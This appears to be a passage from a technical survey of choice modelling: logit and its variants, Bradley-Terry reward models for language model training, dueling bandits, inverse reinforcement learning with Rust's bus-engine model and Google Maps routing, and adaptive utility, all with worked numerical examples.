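In the logit formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options is $e^{V_i - V_j}$, which does not depend on the other options. This is Luce's assumption again, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is convenient because an analyst can estimate utilities from choices among a few options and then predict choices when a new one is added. Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that these predictions are wrong when the new option closely resembles an old one.

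In the usual illustration, commuters choose between a car and a bus that take equally long. If the fixed utility depends only on travel time, half the commuters choose each. Now the bus company paints half its buses red and the other half blue. A logit model with three options of equal utility gives each a third, so the car's share falls from 50% to 33% even though only the buses' colour has changed. Sensible shares would be a half for the car and a quarter for each colour of bus. Bierlaire traces the mistake to the logit model's assumption that the errors are independent. The errors contain everything the fixed utility leaves out, such as fares, comfort and waiting times, and nearly all of this is the same for red and blue buses.

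Changing the error distribution isn't enough to fix this. In McFadden's version, the options are a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. When offered any two, people choose each half the time, so any model that computes the probabilities only from a single number for each option must give all three the same number. But when all three are on offer, half the people choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle. To match both results, a model also needs information about which options are alike.

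Nested logit supplies that information by grouping similar options into nests and letting the errors within a nest share a common part. The two buses form one nest, with a scale $\mu_b$ for the choice between colours, and a second scale $\mu$ governs the choice between bus and car. The value of the nest is the expected utility of the better bus, which exceeds the utility of a single bus by $(\ln 2)/\mu_b$. The car's share is then

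$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\mu/\mu_b}}.$$

If the two scales are equal, the model reduces to the ordinary logit, which gives each option a third of commuters. As $\mu_b$ grows, colour matters less to a commuter's choice, and the shares approach a half for the car and a quarter for each bus. The ratio $\mu/\mu_b$ is estimated from data. When Bierlaire put the one-stop flights in a nest, he estimated a ratio of 0.53, which implies a correlation of about 0.72 between the flights' errors, and a statistical test clearly rejected the ordinary logit model. With the same ratio, the car in the bus example would keep 41% of commuters.

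The analyst has to group the options into nests in advance. Each option can be in only one nest, and the independence assumption still holds within each nest.

Mixed logit lets tastes vary across people. Each person chooses according to a logit formula with their own taste weights $a$, and the overall probability is an average over the population, where $g$ is the density of the weights:

$$P_i = \int P_i(a)\, g(a)\, da.$$

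Suppose half the commuters value the car 4 units more than any bus, measured on the scale of the random error, and the other half value every bus 4 units more than the car. With one colour of bus, 98% of the first half and 2% of the second choose the car, which gives it 50% overall. With two colours, those figures fall to 96% and 1%, which gives it 49%. Each commuter's probabilities obey the independence assumption, but the shares in the population don't, because both buses compete mainly for the same people.

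McFadden wrote out this integral in his 1976 survey and asked whether anyone could find a plausible density that made it easy to compute. Two years later, in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called the independence assumption "quite unrealistic" in many situations and proposed a workable alternative with normal errors that could be correlated. Economists now usually estimate the integral by simulation. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that under mild conditions mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. The drawback is that the analyst must choose a family of densities.

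### The same formula in computer science

With only two options, the logit formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}},$$

which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Computer scientists know the general formula as Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing $c$ as proportional to $e^{\beta r(c)}$, where $r$ is the reward. Their $\beta$, the "rationality" of the person, is the economists' scale $\mu$, and it raises the same problem of identification. A robot that sees someone choose erratically can't tell a careless person from one who doesn't much mind. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields also share the formula for choices over time.

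Jeon and colleagues use this model to interpret much more than explicit choices. Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot has chosen one way of doing it from all the possible ways. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen to do so rather than let it continue, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. But the robot has to guess what the person's options were, and a wrong guess leads it to infer the wrong reward.

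The red bus problem also arises here. Suppose there are nine nearly identical paths to the left of a table and one to the right, all equally good. The formula gives a 90% chance that a person will walk to the left, only because more of the listed paths go left. *LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to Luce's work on choices among a few distinct options, and replaces it with one that accounts for how similar each path is to the others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that people also fail to act optimally in ways that random noise cannot represent.

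### Reward models

The best-known use of the Bradley-Terry formula today is in training language models. Annotators see a prompt and two responses, and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each response a number, and training adjusts the network so that the preferred responses get higher numbers. If response $y^+$ beat response $y^-$ on prompt $x$, the penalty is

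$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))}}.$$

When the preferred response has a reward one unit higher than the other, the model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen and the penalty is 0.31. When its reward is one unit lower, the penalty is 1.31. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this penalty as the most common objective for reward models, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it is just logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no penalty, so even a perfectly fitted model shows only how a response compares with others to the same prompt, not whether it is good. Developers then tune the language model to produce responses with high reward while keeping it close to the original model.

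Annotators don't follow the formula exactly, and how much harm this does depends on the form of the data. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on GPT-3.5 responses, which tended to be short, and GPT-4 responses, which tended to be more informative. When each query paired a GPT-3.5 response with a GPT-4 response and a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's, the reward model scored GPT-4's higher. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, the reward model could score GPT-3.5's higher, even though the annotators' preferences hadn't changed.

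Suppose 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's informative style and pick at random among the three GPT-4 responses. Each of those responses wins about 23% of the time, and the single GPT-3.5 response wins 30%. A logit model assumes that several similar responses would together attract extra votes, so it ranks the GPT-3.5 response above each GPT-4 response. The reversal happens whenever fewer than three-quarters of annotators prefer GPT-4's style.

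Using only pairs avoids that problem, and Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the standard approach. But a third option can still distort the result when people disagree. In simulations, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compared training on two possible answers with training on three. With two, the trained model gave almost all its probability to the answer that the majority preferred. With three, it switched to the other of the original two.

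For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers B, R, G, and 40% rank them R, G, B. B beats R 60 to 40 in a direct comparison. But if every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their total wins. R wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with G, while B wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The fitted model therefore ranks R first and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer R to B, when only 40% do. More data won't help, because no set of three rewards can reproduce all the percentages.

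*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses of two kinds. Annotators lean towards the first kind, as measured by the log-odds in comparisons between the kinds, yet the best Bradley-Terry fit gives that kind the lower average reward. The preferences contain a cycle in which response A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C usually beats A. The case proves that the fitted difference in reward between the kinds can have the wrong sign, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real annotators.

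*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to find out what groups they fall into. For example, at the probabilities computed earlier for the desk layouts, 73% of choices favour the window over the wall, 82% the wall over the middle, and 92% the window over the middle. If these choices come from a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking, the share of people who rank the layouts in the order window, wall, middle could be anything from 55% to 62%. More pairwise choices would not narrow this range unless we knew which ones came from the same person. Asking people to rank all three layouts would let us measure the share directly.

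The comparisons also omit the annotators' reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry model, which learns only which response won, tends to pick up surface features that correlate with winning. If annotators prefer longer answers because those answers contain more correct facts, the reward may rise with length itself. The comparisons may also be unreliable, since annotators work under time pressure and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

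### Bandits whose feedback is a choice

So far the data have been a fixed record. A website can also use earlier choices to decide what to show next, which makes the website the player in a multi-armed bandit.

Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire studied this problem in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). Each time a visitor opens the Yahoo front page, the system picks an article to feature and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks on it and 0 if not. This is a contextual bandit, in which the player sees information about the situation before pulling an arm. Here the information is a list of numbers $x$ that describes the visitor and the article.

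Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that the chance of a click on article $a$ is a weighted sum $x^\top \theta_a$ with unknown weights. It estimates the weights by regression on the past visits in which it showed that article, and features the article with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$

The matrix $A_a$ records what kinds of visitors have already seen the article, and $\alpha$ sets how much the system explores. The second term is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. If $x$ contains only the number 1, this term is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ showings, so it shrinks much as the bonus in UCB1 does. Adding information about the visitor lets the system learn that an article does well with one group and badly with another.

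Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records of more than 33 million visits in which Yahoo had chosen the articles at random. They went through the visits in order, kept only those where LinUCB would have shown the same article, and counted the clicks. With 20 articles to choose from, this keeps about one visit in 20. The remaining visits are a fair sample because the original choice was random. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the visitor's characteristics.

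A click is a crude signal because people click on things they regret reading. Comparisons are often easier to interpret. For example, a search engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and see which method's results get more clicks. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims built a bandit problem on this idea in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). In each round, the system picks two options and the person indicates which is better, but the system receives no reward for either.

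Write $\Delta(i,j)$ for the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$, minus one half. If option 1 is the best, and the system picks $i_t$ and $j_t$ in round $t$, its regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Delta(1, i_t) + \Delta(1, j_t)\right].$$

With the desk probabilities, a duel between the wall and the middle of the room has a regret of 0.231 + 0.424 = 0.655, and a duel between the window and the wall has a regret of 0.231. A duel between the window and itself has no regret, but the system learns nothing from it. The system therefore stops learning whenever it exploits fully, whereas an ordinary bandit player can keep learning about the best arm while pulling it.

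Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims gave an algorithm for a finite number of options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2012). It starts with a random candidate and has it duel each of the others in turn. It drops an option once the candidate has beaten it convincingly, and when some option convincingly beats the candidate, that option becomes the new candidate. The last one left then duels itself for the rest of the game. With $K$ options, expected regret is at most of order

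$$\frac{K \ln T}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the best option's margin over the runner-up, and no algorithm can improve on this order in general. Telling the two apart takes on the order of $\ln T/\Delta^2$ duels, and each costs about $\Delta$, which explains the $\Delta$ in the denominator. The logarithm is the same as in Lai and Robbins's bound, so learning from comparisons alone doesn't make regret grow any faster with time.

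The proof needs two assumptions about the person. If $i$ is better than $j$ and $j$ is better than $k$, then $i$ must beat $k$ by at least the larger of the margins in the other two comparisons, and by no more than their sum. The first assumption ensures that no option beats a poor candidate more decisively than the best option does, so a poor candidate can't survive for long. Bradley-Terry choices satisfy both assumptions, and preferences that run in a cycle violate the first. For a continuous range of options, Yue and Joachims had the system compare its current choice with a slightly altered one and move towards the altered one if it wins. Regret then grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average regret per round still goes to zero.

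In all of these methods, only the system learns. A visitor who clicks or a person who judges a duel has fixed probabilities of responding in each way, and the system only has to collect enough responses to average out the noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes someone who fails to pick the best option, and does not model learning or exploration. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, it is the person who sees the rewards and has to learn from them.

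The greedy learner tried each layout for a day and then settled on the wall. After 1,000 days, an observer has seen one day by the window, one in the middle and 998 against the wall. A logit model fitted to this record puts the wall ahead of the window by $\ln 998$, or about 6.9 units of error. After 10,000 days the lead is 9.2. Duels would be no better if the person judged every one between the window and the wall by those first three days. They would choose the wall each time, and the system would become more and more certain of the wrong answer.

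## Sequences of choices: dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning

Someone who prefers their desk by the window may still leave it against the wall if they are changing offices next week, because moving it isn't worth the trouble for a few days. The models so far treat each choice as if it had no later consequences, so an observer using them would conclude that the person prefers the wall. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to model how each choice affects the options available later. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning.

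### Markov decision processes

Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. These depend only on the current state and action, and earlier history doesn't matter. A discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 says how much a reward next period is worth compared with the same reward now. A policy is a rule that says what to do in every state. The best policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state, where

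$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

This is Bellman's equation. $Q$ adds the reward now to the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

Suppose a bus engine is either fresh or worn. A fresh engine costs nothing to run but is worn by the next period. A worn engine costs 2 per period and stays worn until the manager replaces it. Replacing it costs 3 and takes up the whole period, and the bus starts the next period with a fresh engine. With a discount factor $\beta$ of 0.9, keeping a worn engine forever is worth −2/0.1 = −20. Replacing it whenever it is worn means paying 3 every second period, which is worth −3/0.19 ≈ −15.8. So a manager who looks ahead replaces the engine, although keeping it is cheaper today.

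### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied this framework to one person, Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In the version in Fedor Iskhakov's lecture notes, each bus comes in once a month and Zurcher chooses between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. He notices many things about each bus, but the model includes mainly its mileage.

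Bellman's equation nearly always gives a single best action in each state, so the model doesn't allow Zurcher to replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage. Rust solved this by adding to each action's reward a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that Zurcher sees and the analyst doesn't. The shock might represent an odd noise from the engine, or a mechanic with a free afternoon. Zurcher always takes the best action given everything he sees, but his choices look partly random to the analyst.

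If the shocks have an extreme-value distribution with mean zero, and each month's shocks are unrelated to the last month's once we know the state, we can average them out. The maximum in Bellman's equation then becomes a smoothed version,

$$V(s) = \sigma \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the shocks. The probability of each action, $\pi(a|s)$, is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. This is the logit formula with a scale of $1/\sigma$, except that $Q$ includes the future.

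In the two-state example, write $V$ for the value of having a worn engine. A fresh engine involves no choice and is worth $0.9V$. With $\sigma$ at 1, keeping a worn engine is worth $-2 + 0.9V$ and replacing it is worth $-3 + 0.81V$, so

$$V = \ln\left(e^{-2 + 0.9V} + e^{-3 + 0.81V}\right).$$

The solution is about −12.4, and the manager replaces a worn engine 53% of the time. A manager who ignored the future would replace it only 27% of the time. An analyst who fitted an ordinary logit model to the 53% would conclude that replacing the engine is worth 0.12 more than keeping it in the current period, when it is actually worth 1 less.

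To estimate the costs from data, the analyst writes the likelihood of everything observed. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, and bus $i$ is in state $s_{it}$ in month $t$ when Zurcher takes action $a_{it}$, the likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_i \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it})\; p_\theta(s_{it}|s_{i,t-1}, a_{i,t-1}).$$

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes this as large as possible, solving the smoothed Bellman equation again for every trial value. Suppose an analyst already knows the running costs and sees 530 replacements among 1,000 worn engines. Replacement costs of 2, 3 and 4 predict replacement rates of 68%, 53% and 36%, so the estimate is 3. With many states, the repeated solving becomes slow, and economists have spent decades developing ways to avoid it.

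The data are less informative about how far ahead Zurcher looked. Rust compared a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with one of zero and concluded that the data clearly rejected zero, but the p-value was 0.053, and it is 0.078 after corrections to the code and data. Analysts often assume a discount factor rather than estimating it. The assumptions about the shocks are also convenient rather than realistic, as Rawat and Rust acknowledge. For example, the model treats shocks as independent from month to month, but an engine that makes an odd noise one month will probably make it again the next.

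### From Kalman to maximum entropy

Engineers reached the same problem by asking what a working controller might be optimising. Rudolf Kalman posed this question in 1964 for linear systems with quadratic costs, and it became known as inverse optimal control. For example, suppose a controller sets a deviation's rate of change to $-k$ times the deviation, and its effort is the size of that rate. If $k$ is positive, this rule is optimal when the cost weights squared deviation $k^2$ times as heavily as squared effort. A controller with $k = 2$ therefore acts as if squared deviation matters four times as much as squared effort. If $k$ is negative, the deviation grows, and no such cost makes the rule optimal.

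Stuart Russell put the question in terms of reinforcement learning in 1998. Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward by trial and error, and he asked how to find the reward from the behaviour. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms in Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by describing every reward function for which an observed policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, Krishnamurthy writes this condition as a finite list of linear inequalities. Stated for rewards instead of costs, they are

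$$(P^* - P_a)(I - \beta P^*)^{-1} r \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $r$ lists the reward in each state, $P^*$ contains the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ those under action $a$. The product $(I - \beta P^*)^{-1} r$ is the total discounted reward from each state if the person keeps to the policy. The inequalities say that no single departure from the policy leads to better states on average.

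A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. To get a more informative answer, Ng and Russell chose a reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by as much as possible. This works poorly if the person makes mistakes or cares about something the model leaves out, because there may then be no reward under which their behaviour is clearly best.

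A machine can perform almost as well as the expert it learns from, even if it never recovers the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that does this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For example, a driver might care about minutes, tolls and sharp turns, with unknown weights. If the machine's journeys have the same average minutes, tolls and turns as the driver's, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are.

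Many policies match the same averages, though. Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and a driver's trips average 16. The driver might take the shortest route 70% of the time and the longest 30%, or the shortest 40% and the middle one 60%. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the average. Here it gives the routes probabilities of about 55%, 29% and 15%. Each probability is proportional to $e^{-0.064 \times \text{minutes}}$, so this is again a logit model, in which each minute lowers utility by 0.064.

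For a sequence of choices, the method first works backwards from the destination to find the smoothed values and the choice probabilities, then works forwards to find the average features those probabilities produce. If the predicted journeys have more tolls than the real ones, it increases the penalty on tolls and repeats both calculations. The gap between the observed and predicted averages is the slope of the log-likelihood of the choices, so matching the averages gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood.

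The 2008 version treats chance outcomes too much like choices. It can value an even chance of 0 or 4 at $\ln(\tfrac12 e^0 + \tfrac12 e^4) \approx 3.3$ instead of 2, as though the person could partly choose the outcome. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues corrected this by counting only the randomness in the person's own actions.

### One set of equations, two aims

The corrected method and Rust's model give the same choice probabilities but interpret the randomness differently. In Rust's model the person never randomises, and their choices look random only because the shocks are hidden. The maximum-entropy version has no hidden shocks, and the person acts as if they receive a bonus of $\sigma$ times the entropy of their choice. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average shock on the action the person takes. With two equally good actions and $\sigma = 1$, someone who always takes the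 action with the higher shock gains $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on average, which is also the entropy of a fair coin flip.

Economists find it odd to value randomness for its own sake. Some computer scientists treat the randomness as error instead. An earlier method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people know the values from the original Bellman equation but sometimes fail to pick the best action. With the engine costs above, this method predicts a 60% chance of replacement instead of 53%, because the manager doesn't take into account that he may fail to pick the best action in the future.

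A helper has to decide which interpretation is right. Suppose the helper sees that the manager replaces 53% of worn engines, and it starts replacing all of them. If the manager had good reasons for keeping the other 47%, the value of a worn engine falls from −12.4 to −15.8. If keeping them was a mistake, the value rises from −17.1 to −15.8. The manager's choices are identical in both cases, so the helper can't tell from them whether to step in.

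The two fields also use the reward for different purposes. Economists use it to predict the effects of untried policies, including whether people would be better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car owners, who have long paid one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study estimated their preferences under that tax and predicted that lowering it while raising the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Computer scientists more often use the reward to train a machine to behave well. If the machine will work in the same conditions as the expert, a wrong reward is good enough as long as it produces the right behaviour.

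### Learning routes from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) is probably the largest published application. The states are road segments, the actions are turns, and the journey ends at the destination. The road network has about 200 million states, and the training data came from 110 million trips that people navigated with the app. A learned reward suits this problem because it works for any destination, whereas a learned policy would need separate instructions for each one.

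The final model has 360 million parameters, most of them separate rewards for individual links in the network. The researchers counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from about 43% with the existing hand-tuned costs to about 50%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. Rawat and Rust report a worldwide gain of 16 to 24%, but the higher figure, 24.1%, comes from tests of mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas. Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data on those vehicles.

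They tried several ways to model how drivers plan. The most accurate allowed for random choices over the next ten steps and assumed the single best route after that, and it trained 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. They suggest that people may plan like this, considering nearby alternatives in detail and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because the method beat the next-best one by only 0.4% for driving, and they counted differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122. The form of the reward mattered more than the planning method. In the nine areas, the same method got 46% of driving routes right when the reward was a weighted sum of road features, and 50% with the full model.

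Some of what the model learned has nothing to do with travellers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers went through anyway, so the model gave the gated section a large positive reward, which usefully corrected for the map's error. The trips may also partly reflect the app's earlier advice, since the travellers were using it at the time.

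### Different rewards, identical behaviour

This hardly matters for route suggestions as long as the roads stay the same, but it does matter when something changes. The table gives two rewards for the engine example, with $\beta$ at 0.9 and $\sigma$ at 1 as before.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fresh engine for one period | 0 | −10 |
| Running a worn engine for one period | −2 | −2 |
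| Replacing a worn engine | −3 | +6 |
| Share of worn engines replaced | 53% | 53% |
| Share replaced with a subsidy of 1 per replacement | 68% | 68% |
| Share replaced if engines stay fresh for two periods | 65% | 0.3% |

A manager with reward A pays to have a fresh engine. A manager with reward B gains 6 from replacing an engine but loses 10 in each period spent running a fresh one. Every replacement leads to exactly one period with a fresh engine, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its net value to the second manager is 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3, the same as to the first. The two managers therefore behave identically, and no amount of data on these engines can distinguish them. But if the company buys engines that last twice as long, the first manager replaces more of them and the second almost stops replacing them.

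The general rule is that we can choose any function $h$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

without changing behaviour. Over a sequence of periods, the amount added for reaching a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only the first subtraction remains, and it is the same whatever the person does. In the table, $h$ is 10 for a fresh engine and 0 for a worn one. Counting gives the same result. With $S$ states and $A$ actions in each, there are $SA$ unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities supply only $S(A-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one reward in each state undetermined.

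Economists usually solve this problem by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Suppose we know that running a fresh engine costs nothing and running a worn one costs 2. Under the logit formula, the log probability of keeping the engine is $Q - V$, so $\ln 0.47 = -2 + 0.9V - V$, and $V$ is −12.4. The replacement probability then gives a replacement cost of 3. But if we had wrongly assumed that running a worn engine costs nothing, the same steps would give a *benefit* of 0.8 from replacing it. The model would still fit the 53% replacement probability perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence for the assumption. In some settings, a known reward is easy to defend. Rawat and Rust give the example of readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any time, so an analyst can set the reward for leaving to zero.

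An experiment can replace the assumption. If the same person faces two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, and we know both sets of probabilities and the discount factor, their choices identify the reward up to a constant. In the table, for example, a single trial of the longer-lasting engines would distinguish A from B. We can also predict some responses without knowing the true reward. Both managers respond to the subsidy in the same way because it changes a payoff by a known amount and doesn't change the transition probabilities.

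Computer scientists have tried building the restriction into the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning learns the reward and the $h$ terms separately. It provably recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state and the transitions involve no chance. In one test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. An imitation method failed completely, but an ant with the separately learned reward developed a new way to crawl. Many human choices don't meet these conditions, since people often care about what they do as well as where it gets them.

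Most of these methods also assume that the person's beliefs about the transitions are correct. If we know the reward, we can sometimes estimate the beliefs instead. A study of serving in professional tennis took the reward as known, since the players want to win the game, and estimated what they believed about each serve. It attributed their poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

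The models so far assume that the person is rational apart from random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. They assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly and tries to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

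If we allow any planner, every reward fits the observed behaviour, because we can always imagine a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Suppose someone puts the desk against the wall every day. They may like the wall and be good at getting what they want, hate the wall and be perfectly bad at getting what they want, or not care and do it out of habit. Watching them in more rooms doesn't help, since each explanation can cover the new rooms too. A machine that acts for this person can't limit the damage by being cautious either, because whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

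Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Once a program can produce the behaviour, a few more lines turn it into the explanation from habit, so that explanation is always close to the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the explanation that the person hates the wall and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that they like it and succeed.

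They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably longer, because it has to identify which parts of the behaviour are biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers.

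Critics have replied that an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one available. The laws of physics take some space to write down, but far less than a list of everything that has ever happened. The argument would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, since any physical theory could be replaced by an empty law plus a list of events, and few people accept that conclusion. This is a good reply to the claim about length, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture.

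A preference for simplicity does less to rule out the reversed explanation, because which version needs extra lines of code depends on the programming language. Control engineers, for example, already describe a good controller as minimising a cost, which does harm only if someone builds a machine to maximise that cost. A strict preference for simplicity would penalise whichever version is longer. If every extra bit halves a theory's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. Choosing between theories is also easier in physics, because two theories that predict the same events are equally useful for forecasting them, whereas a helper has to choose which reward to pursue.

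Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour alone. The theorem shows that a machine needs such assumptions too, but they needn't always be strong. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to rule out the explanation that someone hates the wall but puts the desk there every day. Estimating how much impatience distorts someone's choices requires stronger assumptions. Some researchers specify particular biases, such as placing too much weight on the near future, and estimate them together with the preferences. Another proposal is to start with a noisily optimal planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour.

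### Observing an agent while it learns

People also choose badly out of ignorance, which diminishes with experience. Russell (1998) asked whether we could infer an agent's reward by observing it while it learns rather than afterwards. Most later work did not pursue this question. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and the methods that followed mostly learned from experts, whose errors do not shrink over time.

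A Markov decision process can describe a learner if the state includes what the person currently believes about each option. For the person at the desk, the state records how many good and bad days they have had in each place. But the analyst must know the state, such as a bus's mileage, to compute the likelihood in Rust's model, and a learner's state depends on rewards that the analyst never sees.

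## People who are still finding out what they like

Imagine that the person at the desk has just moved to a new office and hasn't sat anywhere in it yet. They expect 60% of days against the wall to be good and 55% of days by the window, so they start against the wall. The first day is bad. That lowers their estimate for the wall to 50%, so they move to the window, where the second day is bad too. Their estimate for the window falls to 41%, and on the third day they go back to the wall. (These figures follow from Bayes' rule if the person thinks the share of good days is either 80% or 40% against the wall, and either 80% or 30% by the window, with even odds in both cases.)

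Every morning they chose the place where they expected to have a better day. Yet they chose the wall on some days and the window on others when both were free, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. A random utility model would attribute the move to the window to chance and treat each day's choice as independent of the others, but they made both moves because of bad days that the observer didn't see.

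### Adaptive utility

In 1975 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed that people who are unsure of their own utility function can learn about it as they learn about anything else, by updating probabilities. They called this adaptive utility. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, calls the unknown part the person's state of mind, $\theta$. Each value of $\theta$ stands for one set of tastes the person might have, and $u(r|\theta)$ is the utility of reward $r$ to someone with those tastes. The person values a reward at its average over the possibilities:

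$$\bar{u}(r) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, u(r|\theta).$$

After trying something, people compare how much they liked it with how much they expected to, and revise the probabilities they assign to their possible tastes. The tastes themselves stay fixed. For a single choice, the best option is the same as under ordinary expected utility. When more choices will follow, it can be worth taking an option that looks worse in order to learn from it.

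Suppose someone has sat against the wall for years and knows that 60% of days there are good. They have never sat by the window, where 80% of days will be good if glare doesn't bother them and 30% if it does. They think the two cases are equally likely, so they expect 55% of window days to be good. If they have only one day left in the office, they should spend it against the wall.

A good day by the window would raise the chance that glare doesn't bother them from 50% to 73%, and their estimate for the next window day to 66%. A bad day would lower the estimate to 41%, and they would go back to the wall. With two days left, starting by the window gives

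$$0.55 + 0.55 \times 0.664 + 0.45 \times 0.6 = 1.185$$

good days on average, slightly fewer than the 1.2 they get from staying put. With three days left, the same calculation gives 1.836 for starting by the window and 1.8 for staying, so they should try the window. They give up 0.05 good days on the first day and gain about 0.086 over the other two. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment that pays off in information. An observer who took the first day's choice at face value would think the person expected to like the window more than the wall, which is the wrong way round.

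The average in the formula makes sense only if the utilities for different states of mind share a scale. Houlding's example is someone who knows apples well but has never eaten a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 6 to them, and a banana is worth either 10 or 0 with equal odds. The banana averages 5, so they buy the apple. But multiplying all the utilities in one state of mind by three leaves the preferences in that state unchanged. If we do this for the state in which they like bananas, the apple is worth 18 there and the banana 30. The apple now averages 12 and the banana 15, so they buy the banana instead. One solution is to assume that the best and worst possible rewards are the same in every state of mind, and to fix their utilities at 1 and 0. Houlding considers that a strong assumption and shows how to construct the scale without it.

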